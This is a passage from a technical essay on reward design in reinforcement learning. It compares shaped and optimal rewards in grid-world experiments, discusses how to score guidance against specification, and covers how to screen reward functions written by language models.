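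In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used the original Hungry-Thirsty task, on a 6 × 6 grid where the corners with food and water varied between environments. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They trained Q-learners on each reward for 75,000 steps, using the learning rate and exploration rate that worked best for that reward in a coarse search.

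Many rewards led to more fitness than any reward that depended on hunger alone. The best one was as follows.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes thirst by an extra 0.04 while the agent is hungry. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some rewards favored avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent didn't eat often enough.

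The best reward is not a shaped or rescaled version of fitness. A policy that never eats or drinks and one that drinks regularly but never eats both have a fitness of zero, but the best reward ranks the second higher. Shaping and rescaling preserve ties between policies, so they can't produce this ranking.

This doesn't prove that every equivalent reward would have done worse. The search covered only rewards that depend on the current state, while shaping depends on two successive states. It therefore left out shaping with a potential based on thirst, which would have rewarded the agent for drinking and penalized it for becoming thirsty again. Such shaping might have worked as well as the best reward found.

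*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) provides a clearer case. The agent lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see only its location, whether it is hungry and whether it is on the same square as the worm. It learns a model of the environment as if these observations were the complete state, and plans far ahead in that model.

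The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. The alternative rewards combine this with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The bonus rewards the agent for actions it hasn't recently taken in that state.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 74.5 |
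| Planner that keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The agent did far worse with the designer's reward than it would have by acting at random. It seems that no shaped or rescaled version of that reward could have helped, as long as the shaping potential depended only on what the agent could see. Shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities, including the mistaken ones in the agent's model, so an agent that plans fully in that model should act the same under every equivalent reward. Sorg and colleagues don't make this argument, and their planner only approximated unlimited planning, but it suggests that the best reward for a limited agent can lie outside the designer's equivalence class.

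The benefit of the bonus depends on the agent's limitation. In one version, the agent could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus was useless at a depth of zero, where the agent ignored its reward altogether, and at depths of eight or more, where it could plan all the way to the worm. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

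### Could one guidance score work for every learner?

Singh and colleagues started their Q-learners with estimates very close to zero. They suggest that the simplest rewards in their search, which were positive when the agent wasn't hungry and zero otherwise, did badly because they were never negative. With negative rewards, a starting estimate of zero is optimistic, which leads the agent to explore. A different starting estimate might have favoured a different reward.

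Wiewiora showed that training on a shaped reward has the same effect as raising the initial Q-values by the potential Φ. A learner whose Q-values start at −Φ therefore learns from the shaped reward just as a learner that starts at zero learns from the original.

Two greedy Q-learners in the corridor both have a learning rate of 0.5 and choose at random between actions with equal estimates. The first starts with all estimates at 0. The second starts with −1 for both actions in A and 0 for both in B, which is the negative of candidate 3's potential.

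The first learner wastes steps by staying before it settles on going straight to the goal, an average of 3 on the sparse reward and 16 on candidate 3. The second learner wastes only 3 steps on candidate 3, because its initial estimates cancel the potential. On the sparse reward, however, it has a 50% chance of never leaving A. If its first action is to stay, its estimate for staying rises from −1 to −0.95, above its estimate for moving forward, and later stays raise it further.

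The sparse reward is therefore better for the first learner, and candidate 3 is better for the second. A score that takes only the reward as input must rank the two rewards the same way for both learners, so it will be wrong for one of them. Adding the learner's current policy as an input, as Devidze and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because both learners start with the same policy of tossing a coin. Their score would favour the sparse reward for both. However, they derived it for learners that adjust a policy directly, and such learners may have no initial Q-values.

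This argument is an inference from Wiewiora's theorem, which covers learners that keep a table of values. The argument rules out a guidance score that is right for every such learner. It doesn't rule out one that is right for a stated class, such as Q-learners that start at zero, or one that is right on average over the learners people use. Few designers would choose the second learner's initial estimates, so a guidance score could be useful in practice even though someone can construct a learner for which it fails.

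Two other experiments by Sorg and colleagues give some reason to hope that guidance carries over within a class. In both, the agent's model was wrong in one part of a grid. In one environment, the agent couldn't tell two dark squares apart. In the other, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model couldn't represent the wind correctly. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards that included a penalty for visiting places where the model had predicted badly.

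In the windy grid, the agent earned 0.0782 worms per step with the dark room's best reward, 0.0806 with the windy grid's own best reward, and only 0.0335 with the designer's reward. The windy grid's best reward also worked as well in the dark room as the dark room's own. These results come from only one agent in two small grids, but the agent showed similar weaknesses in both, and the same kind of reward helped.

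### Reporting two numbers

The designer could report an invariant score for specification and a separate score for guidance, and compare guidance only among rewards that pass on specification. The guidance score has to come with a description of the learner.

Devidze and colleagues similarly maximize their score only over rewards that give no action a higher advantage under the target policy than the designer's reward does. Candidate 4 fails this condition because it raises the advantage of staying in A from −0.09 to 0.11.

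The condition preserves the optimal policy but doesn't measure equivalence. If we halve the sparse reward, the advantage of staying in A rises to −0.045, so the new reward fails the condition even though it is equivalent. A reward that makes staying in A 50 times worse and changes nothing else passes, although it can change the order of imperfect policies. STARC handles both cases correctly, so the table below uses it for the first number. The table also gives two possible guidance scores, the one-step score from before and the average number of steps that the first of the two Q-learners wastes.

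| Candidate | STARC distance from the sparse reward | Passes? | One-step guidance score | Steps wasted by the Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse | 0 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Shaped, Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | Yes | 2.1 | 2 |
| 3. Shaped, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | 0 | Yes | −0.1 | 16 |
| 4. Sparse plus 0.2 per stay in A | 0.71 | No | (0.76) | (No limit in 75% of cases) |

Both guidance scores put candidate 2 first and candidate 3 last among the three that pass. Candidate 4's guidance scores are in brackets because the designer should ignore them. Under candidate 4, the Q-learner has a 75% chance of getting stuck in A. In the other 25%, it moves forward on its first two runs, never discovers the bonus and goes straight to the goal from then on. A designer who trained only one agent could be misled by a lucky run.

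Adding the two numbers would be risky, because a high enough guidance score could then make up for any error in the specification. Using the first number as a filter avoids this, but the designer has to decide how strict the filter should be. A filter that accepts only a distance of zero would reject the sparse reward with a bonus of 0.05 for staying in A, which has the right optimal policy despite its distance of 0.18. If the distances are estimated, this filter might reject every candidate, including exact copies with different shaping.

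The filter would also reject the best rewards in the worm experiments, which is a loss if the designer cares only about what this agent achieves in this environment. Such a designer could skip the filter and judge each reward by the agent's performance, but would still need the original reward to measure that performance.

### Checking a specification

Someone who checks a specification often doesn't know which learner will train on the reward. The score should therefore ignore shaping and multiplication of all rewards by a positive constant. In episodic tasks, it should still change when someone adds a constant to the reward at every step. If the environment may change, the score should also change under redistribution.

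Another option is to build the reward so that part of it doesn't need checking. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that any system that uses language-model feedback in reinforcement learning should add that feedback to the reward only through a potential, or explain why it doesn't. This protects the original reward's specification but doesn't correct any errors in it.

### Choosing a reward for a fixed training budget

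When the training budget is fixed, the designer wants to know how much a given learner will achieve with each reward by the end of training. This is the optimal-reward problem, with the budget as the length of the agent's history. The score should change when the reward is shaped, and it should stay the same under other changes only if the training program removes them. The score also depends on the learner's initial values and the size of the budget, so these must be given or assumed.

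The designer also has to decide whether performance during training counts. It does for a robot that learns while it works, but may not for an agent that trains in a simulator. If training may continue later, the reward should pass the specification test first, because a longer run may expose a flaw that a short one doesn't.

Short trial runs are the most direct way to estimate guidance, but their ranking of rewards may not hold for the full budget. In Sorg's worm-and-fish experiment, a worm reward would have ranked first in trial runs of 10,000 steps, even if the designer's full budget was long enough for the agent to learn to get fish.

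### Screening rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code, and a designer can generate dozens of them with little effort, but most may be unusable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, find that the average candidate fails, so they recommend several rounds of generation to find a good one. The designer therefore needs a way to identify good candidates without training fully on all of them.

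The simplest screen checks only the code. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a second language model reviews each program and checks, for example, that it is complete and uses the environment's interface correctly. This avoids wasting training time on broken programs, but a program that runs without errors can still reward the wrong behaviour.

Other systems train an agent on every candidate. Cardenoso and Caarls aim to find the reward r that maximizes F(L(r)), where L is the learning algorithm and F measures the trained agent's performance. This is close to the optimal-reward problem, so the ranking depends partly on how well each reward guides learning. But a language model also writes F from a description of the task. If the reward and F reflect the same misreading of that description, selection won't reveal the mistake.

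*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) also trains on each candidate reward and counts each one against a fixed budget. Its instructions to the language model separate the control objective from the training reward, which only has to teach the policy to achieve that objective. This distinction between specification and guidance lets the designer judge each candidate by the objective instead of by the return computed from that candidate.

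A wrong reward can produce a high return. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a DoorKey reward that gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. They call this reward flooding.

The method tests each reward in a trial run of 500 episodes, then sends the results and any warnings back to the language model, which revises the code up to three times. The table gives success rates over the last 100 episodes of full training, averaged over ten seeds.

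| Task | Sparse reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains in the first two tasks are large, but they don't show that the warnings themselves helped, because the instructions for revising also included a list of common mistakes that the model didn't get for its single attempt. When Wang, Tang and colleagues gave three language models the same guidance for single attempts and revisions, none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating several rewards and selecting among them, with four model calls and the same number of training episodes, was also competitive.

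One of the warnings shows why invariance matters for screening. The program flags possible flooding when the average return, including any added rewards, is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. Both shaping and rescaling can trigger this rule. In LavaCrossing, for example, the shortest-path potential adds about 1 to the return of every episode, including those that end in lava, so agents that kept dying early in training would trigger the warning, even though this potential eventually produced the best agents. When Wang, Tang and colleagues removed the rule, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and they suspect the rule had been raising false alarms. The comparison used only three seeds, so it is weak evidence.

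A screen can avoid this by comparing the returns of good and bad runs from the same starting state instead of using a fixed threshold. In *PROF*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare runs without training agents during screening. Their dominance score averages two shares. The first is the share of recorded runs whose return is no higher than an expert run's, with some tolerance. The second is the share of noisy copies of the expert's run whose return falls below the same expert-based threshold. They report that agents trained on the selected rewards matched or beat recent alternatives on many standard tasks, though this tests their whole method and not only the score.

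Rescaling doesn't change the dominance score, but shaping can, because the score adds up rewards without discounting them. Suppose the expert in the corridor goes straight from A to the goal, and the recorded runs all stay in A for one step first. Under the sparse reward, every run has an undiscounted return of 1, so all the recorded runs pass. Adding shaping with a potential of −5 in A and B raises the expert's return to 6.5 and that of the recorded runs to 7, so with no tolerance they all fail. With discounting, the expert's return would still be higher, at 5.9 compared with 5.81. Sun and colleagues could fix this case by using the same discount factor as the learner, but shaping could still change the tolerance, which is a percentage of the expert's return.

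An invariant screen can also be too strict for rewards of this kind. Language models often write bonuses for reaching a milestone, such as picking up the key in DoorKey. These bonuses usually aren't potential-based, so their STARC distance from the sparse reward would be greater than zero even if they worked well. A designer could ask the model for a potential instead, such as 0.2 whenever the agent is holding the key. The agent would still get a reward for picking up the key, but would lose that reward if it dropped the key or when the episode ended.

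If the designer wants to allow ordinary bonuses, it makes more sense to check how a candidate ranks varied runs from the same starting state. These should include behaviour that a bad bonus would encourage, such as walking in circles or picking up the key repeatedly. The designer can then test the candidates that rank these runs correctly in trial runs and compare their success rates.

The trial runs need to be long enough. In KeyCorridor, Wang, Tang and colleagues got an average success rate of 49% with trials of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, again with three seeds each. The sparse reward is also worth including among the candidates, because in LavaGap and FourRooms it did better than every reward that a language model or a person had written.
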